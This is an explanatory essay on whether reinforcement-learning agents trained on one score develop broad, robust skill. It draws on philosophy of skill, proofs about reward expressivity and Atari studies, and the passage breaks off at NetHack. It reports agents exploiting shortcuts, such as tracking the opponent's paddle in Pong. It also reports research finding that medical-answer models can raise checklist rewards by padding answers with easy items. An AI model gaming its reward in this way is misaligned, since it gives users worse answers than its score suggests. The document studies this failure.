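# Whether machine learning agents develop multidimensional competence or optimise a single metric

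## What it would mean for a trained agent to be skilled

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high score. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Such agents play board games and video games, drive simulated cars and write software, and some do so better than any person. Training usually raises one number, such as games won, points, correct answers or tests passed. A person who is good at these things has skill, which comes in degrees, serves many goals and holds up when conditions change. An agent with a high score may not have skill in this sense.

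Two imaginary agents train on the same twenty levels of a platform game, in which a figure runs to the right and jumps over pits to reach an exit. Each agent reaches the exit in 90% of its runs. The game's makers then repaint the background but change nothing else. One agent still reaches the exit in 85% of its runs. The other succeeds in only 20%, because it had learned to jump when a certain cloud appeared, and in the training levels that cloud was always above a pit.

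The agents in this example are invented, but real agents fail in the same way. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how an agent can tie reward to accidental features of what it observes, even though the workings of the task stay the same. Scores on the training levels cannot reveal this problem. Yet *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) pointed out that the most common benchmarks of the period tested agents in the environments they had trained in. Its experiments found that agents overfit to surprisingly large sets of training levels. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reviews earlier studies, one of which found that test behaviour differed greatly across models and algorithms on the same problem.

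### How training on a reward works

At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent learns to play well without a programmer writing down the rules of good play. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, describe it as starting from random trials and working towards sophisticated tactics. It ends up with a policy, usually written π(a|s), which is a rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*.

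Reward can differ from the success metric, which is the number people use to judge how well the agent does. In the platform game, the success metric is the share of runs that end at the exit. The designers might use that as the reward too, or they might give the agent a small reward for every step to the right, because a frequent signal is easier to learn from.

Training raises the average return, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. It does so by small changes to the weights, each in the direction (the gradient) that would increase the average return fastest. In the simplest method the agent plays some runs, and the training program then makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed:

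new weights = old weights + step size × return × gradient of log π(a|s)

Suppose the agent stands before a pit and has a 30% chance of jumping. It jumps, and the return for the run is 1. If the policy has a single weight, the log-odds of jumping, and the step size is 0.1, this update raises the probability of jumping to about 31.5%. Many such updates bring it close to 100%.

The formula has no term for pits. The update strengthens the connections that contributed to the jump, and if a cloud and a pit always appear together, it can strengthen responses to both. Which of them controls the jump then depends on factors other than the reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found that the network's architecture and regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting quirks of its training data) could significantly improve performance on new levels. *Observational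 Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* proved that, for a simple control problem with one decision step, gradient training from random starting weights must leave a gap between training and test performance when observations carry irrelevant features.

So the statement that an agent "has learned the game" combines three separate things, which are the high return on the training levels that training selects for, the abilities the agent acquires, and the goal it pursues. The repainted background showed that agents with equal returns can have unequal abilities. An agent's goal can also differ from the intended one. If every exit in the training levels had a red flag beside it, an agent might learn to cross any terrain, under any sky, and to head for flags. If the flag were then moved away from the exit, the agent would still cross the terrain competently, but it would run to the flag and ignore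 the exit.

An agent trained on a single metric can still develop multidimensional skill, because the metric is part of how the agent learned and the skill is what it learned. In *The Shape of Agency*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2021) notes that success in basketball means scoring the most points. This standard creates the sub-goals of scoring and of stopping the other side from scoring, which in turn require shooting technique, footwork and reading opponents' intentions. He also describes Infinite Stairs, a phone game scored by the number of stairs climbed. The game requires only recognising a few stair patterns, tapping quickly and ignoring distractions, and after about a month he had more or less exhausted it. Both activities have a single score, but a high score in basketball requires a wider range of abilities. Researchers dispute whether reward in a rich enough environment would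 suffice for general intelligence, but a single metric can require many abilities whether or not it would.

### Habit and skill

Philosophers discussed a version of the cloud problem long before there were neural networks. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) asked whether a soldier who hits the bull's eye was lucky or skilled, and answered that one has to look beyond the single shot. A skilled soldier can get on or near the bull's eye again when the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves. His later shots count as evidence of skill, and so do his past record, his explanations and the advice he gives his neighbour.

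Ryle used the same thought to separate skills from habits. Both are acquired, but in a habit "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas in a skill "one performance is modified by its predecessors". After early childhood, people walk along pavements by habit. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind uses skill. He tests his footing, is ready for emergencies, and if a new trick works, he keeps it and improves on it. Habits are built by drill, which repeats an action until the response is automatic, as when recruits learn to slope arms. Skills are built by training, which in Ryle's sense includes plenty of drill but also develops the pupil's own judgement by criticism and example.

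Machine-learning training involves an enormous number of repetitions with a reward attached, but it is less like Ryle's drill than it seems, because repeating one response works only while the situations repeat, and designers can vary them. In *Skill*, Carlotta Pavese (2026) calls it a philosophers' myth that reinforcement learning is passive. She draws on psychologists' distinction between model-based and model-free learning, which rests on an experiment. Subjects learn to press buttons for two snack foods, and the experimenters then lower the value of one of them. If a subject now presses less for that snack, the learning was model-based, because the choice still depends on what the action is worth. If the subject carries on as before, the learning was model-free. Pavese considers model-based learning a suitable model of how people acquire skills, because skilled behaviour stays sensitive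 to changes in the agent's goals and merely habitual behaviour does not. Her clinical example is apraxia, a disorder common after strokes, in which a patient may be unable to make the sign of the cross on request and yet make it without difficulty on entering a church.

Pavese's criterion is demanding for artificial agents. The policy does not usually receive the goal as an input, so if the designers change the reward after training, the agent behaves as before, however well it plays. To meet the criterion, the agent would need to observe the goal or have some way of finding out that it had changed.

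In *Acting automatically*, the philosopher Lars Hertzberg (2023) criticises Ryle's distinction between habit and skill, arguing that Ryle conflated two uses of "automatically". The word can explain a blunder, as when someone drops his briefcase in the rubbish bin and carries the rubbish bag to work, or describe a degree of mastery, as when someone negotiates London traffic while discussing Kant. Ryle wrote that the creature of habit does not exercise care, but Hertzberg argues that in the successful cases he does not need to. Hertzberg thinks the dichotomy between habit and skill disappears once the two uses are distinguished.

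Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, defend Ryle by reading him as marking a difference of category: something is a skill if it makes sense to ask how the agent learned it, who taught it and whether it was difficult, even when the answer is "nobody" or "I just could". Hertzberg grants that this separates skills from literally automatic behaviour, but objects that it does not separate them from habits, because one can ask the same questions about effortless mastery. He seems right, but his objection does not undermine the marksman test. Ryle himself, in passages that Bäckström and Gustafsson collect, expected a good pupil to use drilled automatisms inside higher-level tasks. Pavese likewise holds that skills contain habits, such as a tennis player's trained reflexes. An artificial agent's speed and lack of deliberation therefore prove neither that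 it is skilled nor that it isn't. A network that turns an observation into an action in one quick calculation may have the briefcase kind of automatism or the London-traffic kind, and the way to find out is to change the conditions.

### Height, breadth and depth

Shepherd's account makes this measurable. He defines skill relative to a domain, which is a set of goals, some more central than others, with standards of success and usually with restrictions on the circumstances that can arise and on what the agent may do. An agent is skilled at a domain if its success rates are high enough by the domain's standards, and if its successes come from its ability to form good plans and its control over its behaviour. An agent has control if it is constituted so that its behaviour matches its plans repeatedly and flexibly across a well-chosen range of circumstances. In Shepherd's example, a basketball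 player who executes every move exactly as he planned it, but whose plans do nothing for the team, has control but is not skilled at basketball. An agent that succeeds by luck is not exercising skill either, because its success does not come from its control.

Skill varies along three dimensions. Height is the agent's success rate at the domain's goals, with more weight on the central ones. Breadth is the percentage of those goals that the agent achieves at a given success rate. Depth is the range of circumstances in which height and breadth stay good. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Brendan Conway-Smith (2026) applies the scheme to people's control of their own thinking, and says depth distinguishes the flexibility of skill from the brittleness of habit. Kasirzadeh and McGeer draw a similar contrast between the strength of a disposition and its robustness. Their example is a dog that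 sits very reliably on command, but only when it hears its master's voice.

An agent may do well on one dimension and badly on the others, which Shepherd calls partial skill. A clay-court specialist in tennis, for example, has height but little depth.

Suppose that some levels in the platform game also contain keys to collect and pursuers to escape, but that both agents were rewarded in training only for reaching the exit. Testers try them on the training levels, the repainted levels and levels with new layouts. The figures are invented, and each is the share of attempts that succeeded.

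| Agent | Goal | Training levels | Repainted levels | New layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent | Reach the exit | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Cloud agent | Collect the keys | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Cloud agent | Escape pursuers | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Pit agent | Reach the exit | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| Pit agent | Collect the keys | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Pit agent | Escape pursuers | 85% | 75% | 50% |

Both agents have a height of 90%, where height is the success rate at the central goal in the circumstances they were trained in. The training score measures only height.

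To compare the agents' breadth, we can hold the required success rate at 70% and consider only the training levels. The cloud agent achieves one of the three goals at that rate, and the pit agent achieves all three. The pit agent also has higher average success across the goals, at (90 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 85%, compared with (90 + 30 + 45) / 3 = 55% for the cloud agent.

Measuring depth requires thresholds for good height and breadth. Here, a circumstance counts if the agent reaches the exit at least 70% of the time and achieves at least two of the three goals at that rate. The pit agent then has a depth of two circumstances out of three, since on new layouts only the exit stays above 70%. The cloud agent has a depth of zero because its breadth is too poor even in familiar circumstances. If only the exit counts, the cloud agent has a depth of one out of three and the pit agent three out of three.

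The size of the gap between the two agents depends heavily on the weights. If all nine cells count equally, the cloud agent succeeds 26% of the time and the pit agent 76%, a gap of about 50 points. But Shepherd gives central goals more weight, and allows more weight for common circumstances. If the exit gets 80% of the weight and each other goal 10%, and if 90% of play takes place on the training levels and 5% in each of the other circumstances, the averages become 73% and 87%, a gap of 14 points. Anyone who wants to call the agent good at platform games has to consider the rest of the table, though someone who will only ever use it on the training levels may reasonably ignore it.

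Such a table records how often the agent succeeds, but skill under this definition also depends on why it succeeds. Success across a wide range of circumstances makes luck and coincidental correlations less likely explanations, though it does not show that the agent plans. To establish that, researchers have to examine how the network produces its actions.

### Whether a fixed policy can be skilled

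Philosophers who agreed on everything in the table would still disagree about what "skilled" means. Kasirzadeh and McGeer start from Ryle's idea that the skilled agent is still learning. All human abilities get rusty without practice, but on their view practice keeps revising a skill, whereas it only maintains a habit. They conclude that simple reinforcement-learning agents, which solve small mazes or balance a pole, have abilities closer to habits. More advanced systems, which can apply what they learned on one task to another, are starting to develop abilities closer to skills. The difference is one of degree, so there is no single point at which an agent becomes skilled.

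They find four differences between human and artificial abilities that apply across this scale. People acquire abilities in varied real settings, often from teachers who anticipate a beginner's mistakes, while simpler artificial systems may pick up unintended features of their training data, as in the cloud example. Artificial systems also have an advantage here, because people can copy a trained agent whole. Abilities also differ in upkeep. A musician has to practise, whereas a trained network keeps its weights and performs as well next year as today. But the biological need for constant upkeep may also let people adjust continually to small changes, which a stable network may be less able to do.

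Humans and trained agents are unreliable in different ways. Tiredness, distraction and nerves impair a person's performance but not a network's. Yet a simple agent can collapse under a mild, unpredicted departure from its training conditions that would not bother a person. The last difference is adaptability, which Kasirzadeh and McGeer treat as the hallmark of skill. A competent driver adapts to a strange car, bad roads or driving on the other side of the road with very little practice. Advanced artificial agents often need further training to do anything comparable.

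Shepherd denies that skill requires knowledge, and one of his examples closely resembles a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent is trained on a set of stimulus-response pairs that guarantees high success rates in the circumstances common to some simple domain, but it has no notion that its training was for that domain. Shepherd finds it plausible that this agent is skilled, though he allows that he may be wrong. He also accepts what he calls skill for free, which rests on raw ability with little refinement by practice. His example is a giant boxer who is slow and inaccurate but wins every fight by strength, and Shepherd counts him as skilled at boxing.

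Pavese, by contrast, requires a skill to be an ability to act intentionally, with control that follows the agent's changing goals. A fixed set of responses would not meet that standard. Shepherd's definition also refers to plans and control, so the stimulus-response agent qualifies only if a learned response can count as a plan in some minimal sense. He remarks elsewhere that chess computers are "arguably not agents". Asking whether such a system "knows how" to play would not settle whether it is skilled, because people use the phrase so broadly. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), notes that ordinary speakers will say that a puppy trained by drill and reward knows how to sit on command.

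The two views differ on both agents in the table. On Shepherd's account, if the thin sense of "plan" is allowed, the cloud agent has a partial skill, like that of a tennis player who can win only on clay, and the pit agent has a fairly good one. For Kasirzadeh and McGeer, the cloud agent has something like a habit. The pit agent comes nearer to skill, but if its weights no longer change, it lacks human skill's capacity for revision.

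That last condition is less simple than it sounds, because an agent with a memory that carries information from one moment to the next can change its behaviour in response to its own mistakes while its weights stay fixed. Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention meta-learning, in which a system learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, as one thing that narrows the gap. So the useful experiment is to leave the pit agent for a few hundred runs on the new layouts, where it escapes its pursuers only half the time, and see whether its success rate rises. On Kasirzadeh and McGeer's view, a rise would be evidence of what makes an ability a skill, whereas on Shepherd's view the 50% already counts towards the agent's skill and a rise would mean it had more.

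## Whether a single reward can stand for many aims

In *Reward is enough* (2021), the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve a single goal, maximising the reward of an agent acting in its environment. In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) list the abilities the paper covers: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence.

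The reasoning is that a rich environment makes many abilities useful for getting even a simple reward. One of the paper's examples, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) retells, is a squirrel hiding nuts. It needs perception, memory, motor control and some social intelligence, all of which help keep its hunger low. Memory needs no separate reward, because a squirrel that forgets where its nuts are goes hungry. A bolder example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.

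These examples support the claim that one can interpret abilities as serving reward, but they give much less support to the claim that a learner that starts without those abilities would acquire them from reward alone. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an essay published that July, objected that Silver and his co-authors offered no specific evidence and that their thesis was so vague that it was almost meaningless.

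### Aims that conflict

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can produce learning, imitation and even a basic language, but they object to relying on one when aims conflict. They want the reward to be a vector, a list with one number for each aim, and they point to animals as evidence. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. The value the brain assigns to food also rises and falls with hunger, so the value of food relative to water is not fixed.

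*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues against a single reward, but concedes that having many drives does not refute the idea that one is enough, because the reward can depend on the agent's state. If that state includes the time since the last meal, one reward function can give little for food after lunch and a great deal after a two-day fast. The paper considers drives that set a minimum a harder case. An animal has to keep its temperature within survivable limits, for example, and gains nothing by pushing it as high as possible. But an agent that dies loses all its later reward, so a reward-maximiser has a strong reason to stay within the limits. It would still accept a tiny risk of death for a large enough gain, which an absolute limit would forbid.

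If an agent will deal with the same partner many times, a single long-run reward total already includes both persuading the partner today and keeping the partner's trust, because lost trust means lost reward. This also answers Vamplew and colleagues' doubt that a single reward can produce speech sophisticated enough to balance the two aims.

Their strongest example is a change of goals for a self-driving car that has to balance travel time, energy use and expected harm. Suppose its owners decide that energy now matters twice as much. An agent that has learned to predict each quantity separately can recombine its predictions immediately, but an agent that has only received a combined reward has to learn again. This change of goals resembles Pavese's snack-food test for skill. An agent with a single reward can also adapt if its designers give it the current goal as an input and train it on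 many goals, as some do with large sets of generated tasks, but they then have to anticipate the kinds of goal it will face.

Vamplew and colleagues also think a single reward would be a bad idea even if it worked. They compare the pebble collector to the superintelligent agent in a well-known thought experiment, which enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

Silver and Sutton have since considered where reward should come from. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they think progress from human data alone is slowing and that agents should learn from their own experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* lists reward signals they have in mind, including resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results. An agent that receives several such signals still needs a rule for combining them.

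### What a weighted sum cannot select

*Reward is enough* states that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. For instance, the reward for a racing agent may add points for progress and subtract them for collisions. Three hypothetical policies illustrate a limit of weighted sums. Each policy's own scores stay the same from episode to episode.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Sum with equal weights | Worse score |
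|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose policy A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If speed has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted totals are 10*w* for A, 10(1 − *w*) for B and 4 for C. At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so A or B always totals at least 5, and no choice of weights selects C. Maximising the lower of the two scores would select C. No weights select C because it lies below the straight line between A and B when the scores are plotted. If C scored 6 on both, equal weights would select it.

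Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single ordinary reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their average scores on several rewards only if the ranking rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those scores. Apart from a few degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot reproduce rules that maximise the lower of two scores, give one aim strict priority over another, or maximise speed provided that safety reaches a threshold.

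But suppose an agent tosses a coin before each episode and follows A on heads and B on tails. Its average scores are (5, 5), both higher than C's, so someone who cares only about long-run averages should prefer the coin toss to C. The example therefore matters only if every episode has to be balanced. This is true of a taxi, because passengers would not accept danger on half the trips in exchange for great safety on the rest.

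If every episode has to be balanced, the designers can still use a single number by giving the agent the lower of its two totals at the end of each episode. C then earns 4, while A, B and the coin toss all earn 0. This reward is not a weighted sum, and it requires a record of the running totals. The example therefore shows a limit of adding up separate terms, which is only one way to produce a single number.

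*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also points out a trivial way to make C the best policy, which is to give +1 whenever the agent does what C would do and −1 otherwise. This works for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, but the designers have to know the policy already. Skalse and Abate think the reward also needs to rank imperfect policies properly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. In their example about risk, many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, but an ordinary reward ranks the second policy higher because it averages 5.5.

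### Which goals a reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current step, not on its earlier history. On one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if those policies all earn more than any other policy. They proved that for some tasks no such Markov reward exists.

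A single reward cannot always express which policies are acceptable. For example, an agent might go back and forth between two rooms, each with a left door and a right door, and be meant to use a different door in each room. The left and right doors give rewards L1 and R1 in the first room, and L2 and R2 in the second. The two acceptable policies earn L1 + R2 and R1 + L2 per round trip. The two unacceptable policies, which use the same door in both rooms, earn L1 + L2 and R1 + R2. Each pair adds up to L1 + R1 + L2 + R2, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

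Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled tasks at random in small environments, usually with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for depth because depth requires success across changing circumstances.

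An agent with some memory escapes the two-room problem. If its observation includes the last door it used, the designers can reward it for switching doors. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why this helps as part of a more general result. The hypothesis in their title is Sutton's, and holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. They proved that a Markov reward can express a person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms:

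- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does so when a coin toss might replace either of them with chocolate.
- Continuity: for the same person, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.
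- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, and so cannot reverse it.

The two-room task violates the last axiom, because the better door in the second room depends on which door the agent used in the first. The other four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Those four are enough if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history, though computing such a reward may require remembering all of it.

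Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Many people would state such a goal as a constraint, for example the fastest service with an average safety score of at least 0. Suppose one plan scores 2 on speed and 0 on safety, and a reckless plan scores 5 on speed and −1 on safety. The owners prefer the first plan because the reckless one breaks the safety limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows the chosen plan or a very safe one that scores 0 on speed and 1 on safety. With the first plan, the taxi averages 1 on speed and 0.5 on safety. With the reckless plan, it averages 2.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the owners now prefer the reckless one because it is faster. This violates independence, the rule that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change which is preferred.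 Maximising whichever average is lower can violate it too, because one plan can rank above each of two others but below a coin toss between them.

This could be a fault in the goal or in the reward hypothesis. Here the goal seems to be at fault, because a limit on averages allows very safe trips to make up for dangerous ones. An absolute limit on every trip is easier to defend, but it violates continuity, since no gain in speed would justify any chance of breaking it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up goals involving incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples.

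Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one language among several for describing goals. They argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it helps to express. They also cite recent work in which agents track a running total, which lets them pursue goals such as keeping it within a range.

### When an agent must contain a model of its world

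The results so far concern goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something about the agents that achieve them. Their agent receives a goal as an input, and the goal can be a chain of up to *n* sub-goals, such as getting a key, crossing a ledge and then reaching the exit. It can also be a choice between such chains. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem is that the agent's choices alone determine such a model. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the estimate is at most

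√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.05 when *n* is 201, so longer chains require a more accurate model.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a jump over a certain ledge succeeds 70% of the time. The tester tells the agent either to press left first and then clear the ledge at most 60 times in 100 jumps, or to press right first and then clear it more than 60 times. A competent agent presses right, because it will probably clear the ledge about 70 times. The tester then repeats the test with higher thresholds. At around 70 the agent switches to pressing left, which shows the tester that the jump succeeds about 70% of the time.

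The argument fails for a short-sighted agent, which pursues only goals that its first action settles immediately. If jumping sometimes clears a ledge and walking never does, such an agent jumps, whether the jump works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even rough limits on these probabilities from an optimal short-sighted agent's choices. The agent may contain a world model, but it can succeed without one.

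Real agents are rarely competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and still recovered models from them with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals of every length. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that a single weakness can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if it is irrelevant to most of what the agent does well, and so looks for guarantees about particular tasks.

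In Shepherd's terms, the theorem connects breadth with knowledge. An agent that achieves many long goals must have learned how its environment works, though it may not use that knowledge to plan, and it can be badly wrong about rare events. Depth requires more knowledge, since Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, because the agent has to know which of two linked features causes the other. The theorem also applies only to agents that are already competent at many goals, so it gives no reason to expect that training on one reward will produce such an agent.

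### What training on a reward produces

Abel and colleagues set learning dynamics aside. They note that a reward both defines the task and provides the "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. A reward can define a task perfectly and still guide learning poorly.

Founding a company may be the best way for an agent to collect pebbles, but training strengthens only actions that the agent has tried. An agent that sweeps the nearest beach gets a steady reward, and if it never happens to ask anyone for help, training can't strengthen that behaviour.

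*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models that answer medical questions. The reward is a weighted sum over a checklist. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same as a reminder to drink water, but the decision requires clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have, while the reminder is easy to add. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward substantially, whereas a paraphrase changed it by only about one point. An answer that meets every criterion still gets the highest score, so the checklist does reflect the aim of good medical advice, but the easiest way for a model to raise its score is to add simple items. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective and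 does not claim to prove what training will produce.

Using several rewards would solve only part of the problem. In the platform game, separate rewards for keys and for escaping pursuers would have favoured the pit agent over the cloud agent. But no set of rewards on the training levels could have distinguished pits from clouds.

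## Atari and NetHack agents: high scores and narrow play

Deep reinforcement learning had its first famous success with Atari games. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues showed that one method, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), could learn dozens of Atari 2600 games from the screen image, with a new network for each game. By 2020 other agents had passed the human benchmark on every game in the standard set.

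The set-up has changed little since. The network receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and picks a joystick action. The reward comes from the game's points. Researchers usually test the agent on the same game it trained on, although Mnih and colleagues wrote that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations".

### Making the games easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the games after training, mainly to make them easier. Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, so a lower score might only have reflected the added difficulty. An agent that has learned to cross a road, for example, should have no trouble crossing when the traffic stops.

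The researchers altered the console's memory while a game was running because the games' source code is not public. HackAtari, their collection, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a motorway, and one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother climbs towards her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts, and one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts. Other variations only change colours, or move the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels.

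The study tested DQN and two of its successors, C51 and i-DQN, which learn to predict the return of each action, and PPO and IMPALA, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. IMPALA also used a more complex network than the rest. Other agents received the objects on the screen instead of the full picture, and one type of these, the SCoBots, chose actions with decision trees. The agents trained for 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play, and then played 17 games and some 30 variations without further training.

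Every type of agent did much worse on the variations overall. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of 15 games, each tested with one variation, and the other pixel-based agents lost more. The SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. Colour changes hardly affected the agents that received objects as input, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops.

About 130 people, none of them professional gamers, played the same 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, and very much higher in 11 of those. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player. They fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze, though the agents' scores fell further in that game. Most of the changes therefore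 seem to make the games easier for people, but everyone played the variation last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

On average, IMPALA stayed above the level of human experts even on the variations. However, the expert scores come from the original games, and an expert would presumably score higher on an easier version. IMPALA also kept less than half of its original performance in 10 of the 15 games, so how much depth it has depends on whether it is compared with human experts or with its own earlier scores.

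### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The program always moves the opponent's paddle toward the height of the ball, so the paddle stays close to that height. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

Suppose the ball is flying towards the agent near the top of the screen, and the opponent's paddle is also near the top. An agent that follows the ball and an agent that follows the paddle will both move up, return the ball and earn the same points. The score therefore does not distinguish them, just as it did not distinguish the cloud agent from the pit agent on the training levels.

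Researchers sometimes study such agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the network's choice. In Pong, these are the ball and both paddles. A sensible player would also attend to these objects, but the maps do not show how the network uses them.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) separated two cues in Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle, by introducing a "lazy" opponent that stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. This version is no harder for a player who watches the ball, but a PPO agent's average points margin fell from 16.0 to −12.6, roughly from winning 21–5 to losing 8–21, because the agent had been following the opponent's paddle.

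The same paper tested other games in this way. It also trained new agents on the changed versions from the start and had at least three people play each game.

| Game and change | Agent, original | Same agent, changed | New agent trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
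| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing: only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The new Pong agent reached 18.1, so the same algorithm and network can learn to play without the shortcut. The first agent learned the shortcut because its training games never penalised it. Against the lazy opponent, that agent still did about as well as the human players and better than random play, which averages −20.1, though it had far outplayed those people on the original game.

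In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's score fell by 80% in a different maze, and Delfosse and colleagues concluded that it had followed a memorised pattern rather than learned to navigate. The agent's worse performance in Boxing with one arm is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because people also did worse, so the change probably makes the game harder.

The agents that played Kangaroo lacked a skill, rather than mistaking one cue for another. The game gives points for punching monkeys and for reaching the joey, but the agents learned only to punch, and they scored nothing when the monkeys were removed. They had never learned to reach the joey, whereas agents in CoinRun, another video game, cross the terrain competently but head for the wrong place. Even an agent trained without monkeys scored 0, although people scored five times as much without the monkeys as with them. Delfosse and colleagues attribute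 this to the agents never having received a reward for reaching the joey, which left training with no such behaviour to strengthen.

More recent tests with PPO give similar results. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt the games from scratch, trained new agents on 15 of them and then altered the games. Most alterations lowered the scores, including simplifications, and in several games swapping the images of the objects was enough. PPO dates from 2017, so the results are weak evidence about newer algorithms. They also warn that some alterations change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the agent relied on a shortcut. The rebuilt games run fast enough for an agent to complete 100 million training steps in under an hour, and researchers can now vary a game throughout training. The lazy-opponent result suggests that this would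 prevent at least the shortcuts that the variations make useless.

### Points and progress in NetHack

NetHack is a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. To win, the player has to explore more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and bring it back up, and a single mistake can end the game for good. The player earns points for going deeper, killing monsters and collecting gold, among other things. These are all signs of progress, but a player can earn plenty of points without getting far.

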